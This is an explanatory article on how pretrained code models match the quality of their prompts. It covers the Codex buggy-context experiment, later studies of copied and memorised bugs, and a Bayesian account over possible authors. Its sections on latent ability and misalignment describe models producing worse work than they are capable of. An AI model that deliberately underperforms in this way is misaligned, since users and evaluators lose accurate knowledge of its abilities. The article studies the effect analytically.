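# How pretrained language models match the quality of their prompts

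## Language models as text predictors, and what counts as latent ability

A language model trained only to predict text tends to match the style and quality of the text before it. It therefore tends to follow poor writing with more poor writing, even when it could do better. This tendency is quality matching. It is clearest in computer code, because anyone can run the code and see whether it works.

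In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, wrote worse code after faulty functions than it was capable of writing. One faulty Python function from their experiment should return the planets whose orbits lie between two named planets, but it works only when the planet nearer the Sun is named first. For Earth and Mercury it returns nothing instead of Venus. Another should sort the letters inside each word of a sentence, but it looks for underscores between the words instead of spaces. Both run without an error message. Suppose a file contains these two functions, followed by the description of a third that should count how many elements of a list must change for the list to read the same in both directions. A model that usually gets this third function right after correct code may now write something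 that looks fine but returns the wrong number.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of the model as a single function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A further step turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. The software adds that token to the end of the list and repeats the process to generate text.

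The step from scores to probabilities has an adjustable setting, the temperature T. A token i with score z_i gets the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose only two tokens could come next. One begins a correct line of code and has a score of 2, and the other begins a faulty line and has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the correct token has a 73% chance of being chosen. At 0.2, its chance is above 99%, because lowering the temperature raises the probability of the token with the highest score. But if faulty functions earlier in the file have reversed the two scores, a temperature of 0.2 makes the faulty line nearly certain.

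A model's context is all the text it has when it produces its next token, both the prompt and its own output so far. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same for the clean file and the faulty one. The scores differ only because the context differs. Conditioning means choosing the context so that the model predicts the text one wants.

Models acquire this skill in pre-training, when developers feed them billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A model trained on text learns to predict what comes next in a document such as a book (Anthropic, *The persona selection model*, 2026). A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, and its output can wander. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on building a large base model, gives an example in which the prompt spells out "umbrella" letter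 by letter and then begins on "necessary". The model finished the spelling correctly, then switched to Telugu and, without being asked, started to count the written syllables in a place name.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers may train the model further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), reward answers that people prefer, or reward answers that a program verifies as correct, such as code that passes its tests. The assistant still works by continuing a text. In Anthropic's account, the text is a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model fills in the assistant's turns. Codex counts as a base model because it had none of this assistant training. OpenAI trained an existing GPT model further on public code from the software-hosting site GitHub. The company called this fine-tuning, but the model was still trained to predict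 the next token.

### Scoring code

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems they wrote by hand so that the training data would be less likely to contain the solutions. For each problem, the model gets the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then call the finished function with known inputs and check what it returns. A solution counts as correct only if it passes every test. Comparing the model's program with a reference solution works badly because two correct programs can look quite different. Among the Codex samples, wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

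The ordinary pass rate, with one attempt per problem, is pass@1. The more general pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n attempts at each problem (they used 200), counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of picks that contain only failures. With five attempts, one of them correct, pass@1 is 0.2. Six of the ten ways to pick two attempts miss the correct one, so pass@2 is 0.4. Chen and colleagues rejected the shortcut of treating 0.2 as the true chance on each try, which gives 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, because it is biased. The largest Codex model scored 28.8% at pass@1, 46.8% at pass@10 and 72.3% at pass@100.

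Tests can pass wrong programs and fail correct ones. A short list of tests lets some wrong programs through, so HumanEval+, a later version of HumanEval, adds about 764 tests per problem, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports an audit of tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct work. These errors matter less when the same tests are used to compare one model's work in two contexts. But weak tests are especially likely to miss subtle bugs, which are the kind faulty context would be expected to produce, so a comparison that uses weak tests may understate the effect of context.

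HumanEval is also too easy for current models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that the leading models score 95% or more. The benchmark can no longer rank them, but it can still detect a drop in performance when the context gets worse.

How much of such a fall can a remedy undo? Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model passes 60% of problems when correct functions stand above the task and 40% when faulty ones do. A programmer leaves the faulty functions in place, adds a comment asking for correct code, and the pass rate rises to 45%. The recovered share expresses this gain as a part of what the model had lost:

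recovered share = (score after the remedy − score in poor context) / (score in good context − score in poor context)

In the example, the share is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40), or a quarter. A share of 0 means the remedy did nothing, and a share of 1 means the model does as well as it does after correct code. A remedy that teaches the model something new can raise the share above 1.

The recovered share is unreliable when scores in good and poor context are close. If they differ by only two points, one point of noise in the remedied score moves the share by a half. The share can also mislead when a remedy raises scores in good context too. If the comment raised the score from 40 to 50 after faulty functions and from 60 to 70 after correct ones, the recovered share would be a half, yet the model would still score 20 points lower after faulty functions. The nearest published measure is the "performance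 gap recovered" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models that learn from the answers of weaker ones. It is 0 when the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 when it matches a strong model trained on the true answers. Its zero point is therefore a different model's score, whereas the recovered share starts from the same model's score in poor context.

### When a model counts as able

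If we say the model "can" score 60% even while it is scoring 40%, we credit it with latent ability, which is ability that it does not show in a given context but that someone could bring out without teaching it the skill again. Bringing out this ability is called elicitation. Chen and colleagues give two tests for this in an appendix, and a model that passes either one counts as capable of a task.

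1. People can get the model to do the task by a method that draws on what it already has. Their examples are better prompts, fine-tuning on far less data than the model saw in pre-training, and "model surgery", meaning direct changes to its internals.
2. There is some other task that the model can do, and it is known that the model could not do that other task without doing the first.

The Codex test depends on distinguishing fine-tuning that draws out a skill from fine-tuning that adds one, and nobody has defined that difference exactly. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a capability is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activations as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training. A skill that appears after a few hundred training examples could be latent by the Codex test and absent by this one.

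The second test is harder to apply than it looks. *Call for research on evaluating alignment* (Barnes, 2021) restates both tests, and the discussion under the post gives the example that a model that adds three-digit numbers must be able to add single digits. One commenter objected that an outside observer can establish only that the model does something from which the single-digit sum follows, and that the model may be unable to do that sum separately. The reply conceded that the test requires some assumptions about the model's inner workings, but defended its purpose. A model might use knowledge in planning that it has no way to state, much as people have skills they cannot describe. For code, judgments of latent ability rest almost entirely on the first test.

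Chen and colleagues describe a HumanEval problem that the largest Codex model solved with a probability of 0.005 per attempt. In a hundred attempts, the model would have about a 39% chance of at least one success, but few people would say it is able to solve the problem. Harding and Sharadin consider a more extreme case, an imaginary model that picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any program but has almost no abilities. They conclude that ability requires reliable success. They attribute to most practitioners the view that a model is able to do a task if it succeeds reliably under some set of conditions, which include the prompt.

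They think this view still counts too much as ability. A model told to answer "57" to every question will be right when asked for 23 + 34, without doing any addition. So they also require that, in the chosen conditions, the model reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying", and leave open whether a model really tries to do anything. One sign of trying is that the output changes when the task changes (from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34) but not when only the wording does ("plus" instead of "+").

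Harding and Sharadin's rule applies to the file with the planets, where the description of the third function specifies the same task whatever code is above it. If replacing the faulty functions with correct ones turns a wrong answer into a right one, the wrong answer was probably directed at something other than the task, such as matching the rest of the file. Under the rule, an evaluator should then set that answer aside instead of counting it against the model's ability.

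### When a model counts as misaligned

Chen and colleagues wanted the notion of capability for a further purpose, which was to say when a model is misaligned with its user. By their definition a model is misaligned if it produces one output where the user would prefer another, and two things hold:

- the model is capable of producing the output that the user would prefer;
- the model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants the one from situations where the user wants the other.

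They call a model that fails the first condition "incompetent". They include the second condition because users sometimes want faulty code. A teacher preparing a debugging exercise might have a file much like the one above, and a model that could not tell the teacher from a careless programmer could not serve both.

Chen and colleagues had better evidence for the first condition than for the second. They could cite the model's lower rate of bugs after correct code as evidence for the first. They addressed the second by putting an instruction to write correct code in the prompt and assuming that light fine-tuning could teach the model to detect that instruction. The assumption is reasonable, but they did not test it.

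Outside programming, one condition can hold without the other. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) measured how often models ask a clarifying question when a request is vague. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, did so 1.6% of the time, and a single prompt that encouraged questions raised this to 38.4%. The paper concludes that the ability was "suppressed rather than absent". But prompting also raised the rate to 42.8% on requests that were already complete, so although the model could ask questions, it is much less clear whether it could tell when the user needed one.

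Another objection in the discussion of Barnes's post was that users want code to have other qualities besides working, such as being short and clear, so a model that does worse on one count may be doing better on the rest. The commenter thought the Codex result would survive this objection, and it probably does, since a function that returns wrong answers is of little use even if it is short and clear. Chen and colleagues noted in a footnote that the definition "has various problems and subtleties". Quality matching is a weaker claim, which requires that the model could have done better and that its work followed the quality of the context, but leaves open what the model could tell about the user.

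A low score alone does not show that a model has latent ability. Two models might each pass 30% of problems placed after faulty functions, but with correct functions there instead, the first might pass 31% and the second 60%. The problems would be too hard for the first model, while the second would have had ability it was not showing. The original scores could not distinguish the two cases. A single failure is even weaker evidence because, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns, a model may miss one item through ambiguous wording, an unlucky draw or an error in reading off its answer.

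Another possible explanation for the second model's 30 missing points is that faulty code is so unlike anything in the training data that it disrupts the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues called this a robustness failure and thought it unlikely to matter much, because GitHub holds plenty of poor code and they had chosen common bugs, such as single-character typos and off-by-one errors. That is a judgement about the training data, and a direct check would place correct but equally unusual code above the task and see whether the score falls as far.

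## Buggy code in the prompt and the code that follows

A model completing a buggy file can write a faulty function for at least three reasons. It may match bugs in the file's other functions. The unfinished function may already contain a bug, so that even a sensible ending produces a program that fails. Or the model may repeat a bug from its training data. The output looks much the same in each case, but only bugs in other functions give a clean test of quality matching. Those bugs don't make the task harder, so if the model does worse, it is because of the context.

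### The Codex experiment

Chen and colleagues ran a test of this clean kind in 2021. They took the first 30 HumanEval problems in alphabetical order of function name and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each one. Most prompts contained three solved problems followed by the task, with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy. The other prompts contained only the task. The examples were drawn at random from the 30 problems, excluding the task itself. Chen and colleagues ran Codex models of several sizes on 158 of the HumanEval problems at a temperature of 0.2.

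One of the 30 is the planets function from the opening example. It looks up each planet's position in a list that starts with Mercury at 0, and its bug is in the last line:

```python
# with the bug
return planet_names[planet1_index + 1 : planet2_index]

# one way to correct it
low, high = sorted([planet1_index, planet2_index])
return planet_names[low + 1 : high]
```

Earth and Mercury are at positions 2 and 0. The buggy line selects everything from position 3 up to position 0, which is nothing. The corrected version puts the positions in order first and returns Venus. Both versions have the same description, and the task below them doesn't require either one.

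Codex did worse after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist, and perhaps get worse, with more data, parameters and training time. They plotted the pass rates but gave no numbers in the text, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size.

The gap between scores with bug-free and buggy examples may also widen with model size even if larger models are no more sensitive to their context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buggy examples lowered every model's score by a fifth. A small model would fall from 10% to 8% and a large one from 30% to 24%. The gap would triple from 2 to 6 percentage points, although both models lost the same proportion of their score.

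Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones. Part of the gap between good and poor context is therefore a gain from the correct examples, and the rest is a loss from the buggy ones. The gain could come from Codex matching the higher quality of the correct examples, or from seeing three demonstrations of what a HumanEval problem and its solution look like. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

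In some prompts, Chen and colleagues added a comment just above the task that told the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". This helped a little but did not close the gap between prompts with buggy code and prompts with correct code. A base model like Codex treats such a comment as another line of the file, and this line mentioned bugs.

Chen and colleagues wanted buggy code that compiles and often runs but gives a wrong answer. But in their paper's sample prompt, the third function, which should list the prime numbers below n, ends with `return x if is_prime(x)`. Python rejects that line because it has no `else`, and one such line stops the whole file from running. Codex may therefore have been responding partly to code that was plainly broken, which makes it somewhat more plausible that odd input merely confuses the model, as an objector might argue.

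The result is five years old and covers models with at most 12 billion parameters. It is still a direct demonstration, because the task stayed the same while the quality of the unrelated code around it changed. But Chen and colleagues did not sort Codex's failures by type, so the higher failure rate does not show whether the model's work got worse in general or whether it repeated particular things it had just read.

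### Bugs in other functions

Early code models often copied useless code from their prompts. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022), Jones and Steinhardt placed one unrelated function above each HumanEval task. The function had a proper description, but its body was a single useless line, such as `pass`, which does nothing, or `return False`. Codex solved 32.9% of the problems without the extra function and between 2.4% and 10.6% with it, depending on the line. Averaged over the five lines tested, 81% of its answers contained the useless line word for word. Salesforce's CodeGen fell from 25.6% to between 1.5% and 11.0%.

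This is not always a mistake. A programmer who has written one empty function may well want another, and Jones and Steinhardt suggested that code on GitHub may often follow this pattern. But Codex also wrote `return False` in functions whose first line indicated a different type of result, where no programmer would want it.

Their anchoring tests used wrong functions that were much closer to the right answer. In psychology, anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just heard. To build the equivalent in code, Jones and Steinhardt proceeded in three steps:

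1. They copied the name and inputs of the function that the model had to write.
2. They added the first few lines of the correct solution, then went wrong with a loop that only printed each input.
3. Below this they put the real task, with the same correct opening lines already filled in, and let the model finish it.

When the prompt included one line of the solution, Codex solved 47.2% of problems without the wrong function above and 29.9% with it. With seven lines, the rates were 70.9% and 40.0%. Whenever the prompt included at least one line of the solution, 32% to 61% of Codex's answers contained the start of the printing loop. Codex often worked the loop into an otherwise different solution, and 3% to 11% of all answers did this and still passed the tests.

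When no lines of the solution were filled in, however, the wrong function did not lower Codex's pass rate, which was 34.1% with the function and 32.9% without it. If Codex matched the quality of its prompt, its pass rate should have fallen here too, because a function that only prints its inputs is about as poor an answer as one could put above the task. The pass rate fell only when the task and the wrong function had the same opening lines, so that Codex could continue by copying the next line of the wrong function. These results therefore look more like repetition than a general drop to the quality of the code in the prompt.

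Repetition explains less of the Codex experiment. The buggy functions in its prompts solved different problems from the task, so few of their lines would have fitted into the answer. A model could still repeat a type of bug, such as an off-by-one error. Even so, the experiment by Chen and colleagues is better evidence for quality matching than the anchoring tests, although those tests measured more.

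Both groups wrote their faulty code on purpose, whereas Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, studied the faults that programmers leave in ordinary code. They collected 100,000 Python files from GitHub projects that began after CodeGen's training data ended. They gave CodeGen each file up to the description of one function and sampled ten versions of the function's body. They checked the file with and without the model's addition using Pyflakes, a tool that finds certain errors without running the code, and attributed to the model any error that appeared only with the addition.

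CodeGen was much more likely to make an error when the file already contained one of the same type. These are the figures for the version with 2 billion parameters:

| Type of error | How often the model made it after code with the same error | Times as likely as after code without it | Share of the model's errors that followed such code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name used but never defined | 26.3% | 7.8 | 26.0% |
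| Variable defined but never used | 14.1% | 8.5 | 8.6% |
| Text template with nothing to fill in | 20.6% | 215.5 | 35.1% |
| Name redefined before any use | 2.4% | 21.2 | 22.3% |
| Local variable used before it has a value | 7.0% | 108.7 | 1.1% |

The largest figures are weak evidence of a loss of ability. A text template with nothing to fill in is harmless, and the model wrote one in roughly 0.1% of cases when the file had none. A file that contains one was probably written by a programmer who uses them out of habit, and the model copied that style.

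Undefined names matter more, because they can crash a program. But Ding and colleagues cut off each file at the function to be completed. If the programmer had defined a helper function further down, Pyflakes would flag both the programmer's and the model's calls to it as undefined names. The model's flagged call could therefore be a sensible call to a function that exists in the full file. This may account for some of the factor of 7.8.

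About 74% of the completions that contained an undefined name followed code with none, so a similar error in the file could not have caused most of these errors. Even if faulty context caused every extra error in the remaining cases, it would account for only about 23% of the total (26.0% × (1 − 1/7.8)). Ding and colleagues also did not correct the errors in a file and run the model again, so they could not separate the effect of the errors from that of the file's other features. The study shows that models and programmers make the same types of error in the same files, as quality matching predicts, but other explanations predict this too.

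### A bug in the unfinished function

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put the bug in the very function the model had to finish. One of their examples should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, given a list of deposits and withdrawals. The correct version adds each amount to the balance, and the buggy version subtracts it:

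```python
balance = 0
for op in operations:
    balance -= op    # should be +=
```

The natural next step is to return True if the balance is below zero. After the buggy line, that check reports an overdraft when someone deposits money. To make the function work without changing the lines above, the model has to reverse the test and return True when the balance is above zero. CodeGen-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, wrote a different ending from the one it wrote after correct code, but the finished function still reported an overdraft after deposits of 1 and 2.

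Dinh and colleagues built two sets of such problems. For buggy-HumanEval, they took correct solutions and replaced one operator with its opposite, such as `+` with `-` or `>=` with `<`. They kept only changes that made the program fail a test, then cut the program off somewhere after the change. This gave 1,896 unfinished functions from 107 problems. For buggy-FixEval, they used real mistakes from programming contests. They paired a rejected program with the same person's later accepted one and gave the model the first half of each. After they checked the pairs by hand, 292 remained.

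The models scored much lower when the code they had to continue contained a bug. On buggy-HumanEval, CodeGen-2B's completions passed 54.9% of the time after a correct first part and 3.1% after a buggy one. On buggy-FixEval, the rates were 37.8% and 4.3%. Other versions of CodeGen did about as badly, and so did InCoder, a model that can fill gaps in code as well as continue it.

Very little of this collapse is evidence of quality matching, because the bug changes the task. A buggy first part gives away less of the solution than a correct one and adds an obstacle, so a skilled programmer who could not edit the earlier lines would struggle too. In 25 of the pairs of contest programs, the first half of the rejected program was certain to print a wrong answer for some input, whatever code followed. Dinh and colleagues kept these pairs because they fit the definition of the problem.

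It is fairer to compare the buggy prompts with prompts that leave out the first part of the code. With only the description and the function's first line, CodeGen-2B passed 9.3% of buggy-HumanEval, so the buggy code lowered its pass rate by about 6 points. The other 46 points of the gap between correct and buggy code came from the correct code helping the model.

The way the model failed is also evidence against quality matching. When Dinh and colleagues read through failed samples from CodeGen-2B, they found that in 90% of instances the model had not reacted to the bug, and its usual endings were the same as after correct code. Such an ending is often good code that fails only because of the line above it. If the model were matching quality, it would write a worse ending because of the bug. In other failures, the model did change its ending but could not work around the bug. In one of the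 successes, the bug had turned a "not equal" test into an "equal" test, and the model added a command to skip those cases, which made the function correct without reversing the test.

Dinh and colleagues tried three repairs:

- They deleted the unfinished code and let the model start again from the description.
- They found the most suspicious line, had InCoder rewrite it, and then let the model continue.
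- They let the model finish the function and then passed the whole program to RealiT, a separate model trained to repair bugs.

One method looks for the buggy line by comparing each token's probability with that of the model's most likely token. In one example, the buggy `==` had a probability of 0.01 while `!=` had 0.95, a gap wide enough to suggest a mistake. The method picked the right line about 82% of the time on buggy-HumanEval and 53% on buggy-FixEval. A model's probabilities can thus contain good evidence of a bug even though the model completes the code without accounting for it.

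The table gives the pass rates for CodeGen-2B, with the recovered share worked out from them.

| Condition | buggy-HumanEval | Recovered share | buggy-FixEval | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first part | 54.9% | – | 37.8% | – |
| Buggy first part, no repair | 3.1% | 0% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Delete and start again | 9.3% | 12% | 8.6% | 13% |
| Rewrite the suspicious line, then continue | 24.9% | 42% | 7.2% | 9% |
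| Finish, then repair the program | 23.6% | 40% | 4.7% | 1% |

The two repairs that used another model worked well only on the artificial bugs. RealiT is designed for errors such as wrong operators, the kind buggy-HumanEval contains. On real contest mistakes, deleting the code worked best of the three. These shares do not measure CodeGen's latent ability, since InCoder or RealiT did part of the work.

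On correct code from buggy-HumanEval, however, the repairs lowered CodeGen-2B's pass rate. Rewriting the most suspicious line reduced it from 54.9% to 49.6%, and sending the finished program to RealiT reduced it to 27.7%. For a programmer who does not know whether a file has a bug, the table suggests that RealiT would hurt more on clean files than it would help on faulty ones.

### Bugs learned in training

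A model may also write a bug because the bug was in its training data. Public code contains many old versions of programs, including some with mistakes that were later fixed. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, tested this with 16,899 bugs from Java projects, each of which a programmer had later fixed by changing a single statement. They gave a model the code above the bug and checked whether it then wrote the bug or the fix. They left out cases where the programmer had changed other code at the same time, so the code above the statement was the same in both versions.

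The largest Codex model available to Jesse and colleagues reproduced the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times, or 1.96 bugs for every fix. It wrote neither in the other 10,180 cases. They checked 401 of those completions by hand and found that about 90% were wrong.

This ratio does not show quality matching, because the code above each bug was ordinary project code, and Jesse and colleagues had no cleaner or dirtier version to compare it with. The ratio of bugs to fixes also fell from 1.94 in the smallest CodeGen model to 1.30 in the largest, whereas the gap in the Codex experiment widened with model size.

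The bugs that Codex reproduced had also lasted longer. Programmers had taken a median of 265 commits (saved changes to a project) to fix them, compared with 106 for the cases where Codex wrote the fix. A bug that stays in a project longer has more chances to enter a training set, so memorisation could explain the difference. Alternatively, these bugs may be hard for both people and models to detect.

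Jesse and colleagues then put a comment before the line, written by another model that had been given the fixed code. Codex's ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.96 to 1.03. Fixes rose from 2,267 to 5,149, but bugs also rose, from 4,452 to 5,329. The comment made Codex more likely to write one of the two known lines, and it may have given away part of the answer, since the model that wrote it had the fixed code.

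Comments based on the buggy line are a better test of whether comments themselves help. Codex still improved with these comments, to a ratio of about 1.56, but all the models from CodeGen and PolyCoder, another open family of code models, got worse. Only the Codex result therefore offers some support for the idea that well-commented code leads a model to write better code.

Newer chat models showed the same tendency to repeat old bugs. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. They gave seven models everything above the buggy line and compared the line each model wrote next with the original bug and the fix. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the exact fix 151 times and the exact bug 152 times. Another 32 of its lines were closer to the bug than to the fix, so 82.6% of its 184 buggy lines were identical to the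 original bug. For Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, the figure was 15.0%. Guo and colleagues compared only the text and ran no tests, so a correct line written differently from the fix could count as a failure.

The models also completed lines with no known bug. GPT-4 wrote the exact correct line 29.9% of the time for these, compared with 12.3% for lines where a programmer had once made a mistake. Both groups of lines came mostly from the same files, so poor surrounding code is unlikely to explain the difference. Either the lines with a history of bugs were harder, or the model had memorised the mistakes.

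A model that reproduces a bug from the original code has not necessarily memorised it. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the program needs to read the outline of one shape, `p1`, and then of another, `p2`. The original programmer wrote `p1` both times, and so did GPT-3.5. A person can make this mistake by copying a line and forgetting to change one character, and a model that tends to repeat what it has just read could make it without having seen the file in training.

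Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do*, checked the training data. They used the same Java bugs as Jesse and colleagues, and chose models, including three sizes of StarCoder2, whose training code came largely from a public collection called The Stack v2. They searched a compact index of the collection to see whether it contained the buggy version of each passage, the fixed version, both or neither.

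The training data contained neither the bug nor the fix for 67% of the pairs. When it contained only one of them, that was more often the fix. Yet the models wrote the bug far more often than the fix. They did so even more when the bug was in the training data, but having only the fix there helped very little. Memorisation therefore makes the problem worse but doesn't explain all of it. Some of the labels for what the data contained must be wrong, because Al-Kaswan and colleagues had to add surrounding code to short passages, and a match could be partly to that added code.

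Al-Kaswan and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to each token of the buggy and fixed versions. The fix scored higher on both its least likely and its most likely token, whether or not the models had seen the bug in training. A measure of how unevenly the probabilities were spread favoured the bug when only the bug had been in the training data. A model can therefore rate the fix higher by some measures and still write the bug. Part of the reason may be that it chooses one token at a time. If the bug begins with a slightly more likely token than the fix, the model can start writing the bug before it reaches the part of the line where the fix would have scored better.

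## Why a text predictor would match the quality of its prompt

The leading explanation for the Codex experiment is that the code in a file is evidence about who wrote it. Careful and careless programmers both put code on GitHub, and a programmer who has made two mistakes in a file is more likely than most to make a third. A model that predicts such files well will therefore give bugs a higher probability when the file already contains some. Copied lines and memorised bugs don't easily explain the result, because the buggy functions in the prompt solved different problems from the task.

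### A sum over possible authors

Suppose that every document in the training data has one author, and that authors come in different types. The probability of the next piece of text is then

P(next text | context) = Σ P(author | context) × P(next text | author, context)

where the sum runs over the types of author. The first factor is the probability that this type of author wrote the context. The second is the probability that such an author would go on with the text in question. The prediction is thus an average of what the different authors would write, weighted by how likely each one is to be the author of this document. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

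P(author | context) ∝ P(context | author) × P(author)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(author) is the share of documents by that type of author in the training data.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used this formula, with "concept" in place of "author", to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. A concept here is a hidden property of a whole document, such as being a short biography. The lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" make it more likely that the document is a biography, and in biographies a nationality often follows a name, so the model completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". The hidden property could just as well be the writer's skill.

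In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) treated the hidden property as an author. He trained a small network on 10,000 documents from an invented encyclopedia. Each document listed statements by a single author, who believed one set of claims, a different set, or both, even where they contradicted each other. Nothing in the documents identified the author, but a simple classifier could tell the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for one type of author, 89% of the statements it produced matched that type.

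Janus gave the idea its best-known name in the essay *Simulators* (2022), which describes the model as a simulator and the writers and characters whose text it produces as "simulacra". The model and its simulacra can differ in skill, because predicting people well includes predicting their mistakes. A year earlier, Chen and colleagues had similarly described Codex as "trying" to continue the prompt more than to help the user. They expected it to follow confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, even when it could write better code. They also expected some flaws after fairly good prompts.

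The formula alone explains very little, because it is true of any collection of documents with authors. The explanation also requires that the model's predictions roughly follow the formula, and that poor code in the prompt affects them mainly by shifting weight towards authors who write poor code. The second claim could be false because the context appears in both factors of the formula. If every programmer tended to repeat mistakes from earlier in the file, earlier bugs would make later ones more likely even if the weights on the authors stayed the same. Evidence on whether models hold an internal estimate of skill comes mostly from models that play chess.

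### Careful and careless programmers

Suppose half of all authors are careful and write bugs in 5% of their functions, while the other half are careless and write bugs in 40%. In an empty file, a model trained on their code would write bugs at the average rate, 22.5%. Even a perfect predictor of this training data would write bugs at this rate, so better prediction would not remove the bugs.

If the file begins with three clean functions, the weight on the careful author rises to 80%, because a careful author writes three clean functions in a row with probability 0.95³, or 0.857, and a careless one with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. The predicted bug rate then falls to 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 40%, or about 12%.

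If the three functions are buggy instead, the probability of three buggy functions is 0.05³ for the careful author and 0.4³ for the careless one. The odds are 512 to 1 that the author is careless, so the predicted bug rate is almost exactly the careless author's 40%.

| Functions already in the file | Predicted bug rate if all are clean | Predicted bug rate if all are buggy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
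| 1 | 18.5% | 36.1% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 12.0% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 40.0% |

A heading at the top of a file is also evidence of whether the work is careful. If the heading is three times as common above careful work as above careless work, it lowers the predicted bug rate in an otherwise empty file from 22.5% to about 14%. When three buggy functions follow the same heading, it reduces the odds that the work is careless from 512:1 to 171:1, which lowers the predicted bug rate from 39.9% to 39.8%. The heading would have to be 512 times as common above careful work to bring the odds back to even.

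This may be why Codex improved so little when a comment told it to write correct code. Because the comment mentioned bugs, it may even have been weak evidence that the author writes buggy code. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), an essay that builds on *Simulators*, Nardo points out that a forum rule against discussing pink elephants makes a reader expect that people there do. Extravagant praise in a prompt can also backfire, because a character with an IQ of 9,000 probably comes from bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes.

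### Why one bug outweighs four clean functions

In the example, a bug is eight times as likely to come from a careless author as from a careful one. A clean function is only about 1.6 times as likely to come from a careful author, because careless authors get most of their functions right. If a file starts with a single bug, the careless author is still slightly more likely after four clean functions, and the careful author becomes more likely only after the fifth.

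Nardo noticed the same asymmetry in manners, since rude people are sometimes polite but polite people are never rude. He concluded that a chatbot playing a polite character would eventually turn rude and stay that way, because one rude remark rules out the polite character, while a polite remark is consistent with both.

Readers of *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* showed that its argument doesn't prove that a model playing a polite character will inevitably switch to a rude one. Suppose the polite character always says A, and the rude one says A or B with equal probability. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the polite character, which makes a later B less likely. If the two characters start equally likely, the chance of ever seeing a B is only one half. Cleo Nardo, who wrote the post, accepted the correction. Some readers still thought a switch was inevitable, because a model can read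 only a limited amount of text at once and eventually loses the early evidence of politeness.

The correction also applies to code. The functions a model writes become part of its context, so a model that starts with an empty file will drift towards writing as one type of author. If it follows the formula exactly, it will end up as the careless author half of the time, the same share it started with. After it has written three buggy functions, its chance of ending up as the careful author is only 1 in 513.

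Real models do not follow the formula exactly. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a property that exact Bayesian prediction must have. If a model adds examples it generated to its data, its predictions should stay the same on average, because those examples contain no new information. They tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. The property held over short runs, but in some settings the predictions drifted over longer ones. A model that writes a long file might therefore drift towards one kind of author more often than the formula implies, though tests on artificial data cannot show which kind.

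### The best author as a ceiling

The predicted bug rate in the example is an average of the authors' rates, so it can't fall below the careful author's 5%, however many clean functions come before the task. A good prompt can therefore make the model write at most as well as the best author in the training data.

This ceiling assumes a temperature of 1, so a model can exceed it at lower temperatures. Suppose a single token decides whether a function is correct, and the model gives the faulty token a probability of 40%. At a temperature of 0.2, which Chen and colleagues used, the model would pick the faulty token only about 12% of the time, and almost never if its probability were 5%. If programmers make different mistakes, the most common way to write each line can be better than any one programmer's work. But on a task that careless authors usually get wrong, a low temperature makes errors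 more likely. A model that gave the faulty token a probability of 60% would pick it about 88% of the time.

In *Simulators*, Janus rejects the ceiling for a different reason, arguing that a model learns the rules behind its training data as well as the examples in it, and can combine them in ways that no author did. The main example is the Decision Transformer, which learned from records of random behaviour and could then be made to perform far better than random. However, Xie and colleagues found that very small models trained on artificial documents built from five concepts could not learn from prompts based on other concepts. This result may not hold for large models trained on real text, so it is unclear how far a prompt can take a model beyond the best authors in its training data.

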